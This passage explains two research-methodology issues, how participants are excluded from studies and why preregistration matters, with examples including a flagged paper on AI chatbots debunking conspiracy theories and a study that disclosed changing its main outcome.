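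The reasons for excluding participants matter as well as the number excluded. Jones and colleagues excluded 17 of 140 students from their first experiment, mostly for getting an easy attention check wrong. This removes careless answers, but also people who may resemble a tired analyst at the end of a shift. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* describes a published paper whose stated criteria did not match those used in its analysis. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave substantively the same result, which the journal was still evaluating.

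Preregistering a study, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, lets readers see when researchers depart from it. Jabbour and colleagues preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, but their main text reports treatment decisions. They disclose the change and report that the diagnoses showed similar trends. Without the plan, readers could not check whether they had chosen the outcome after seeing the results.
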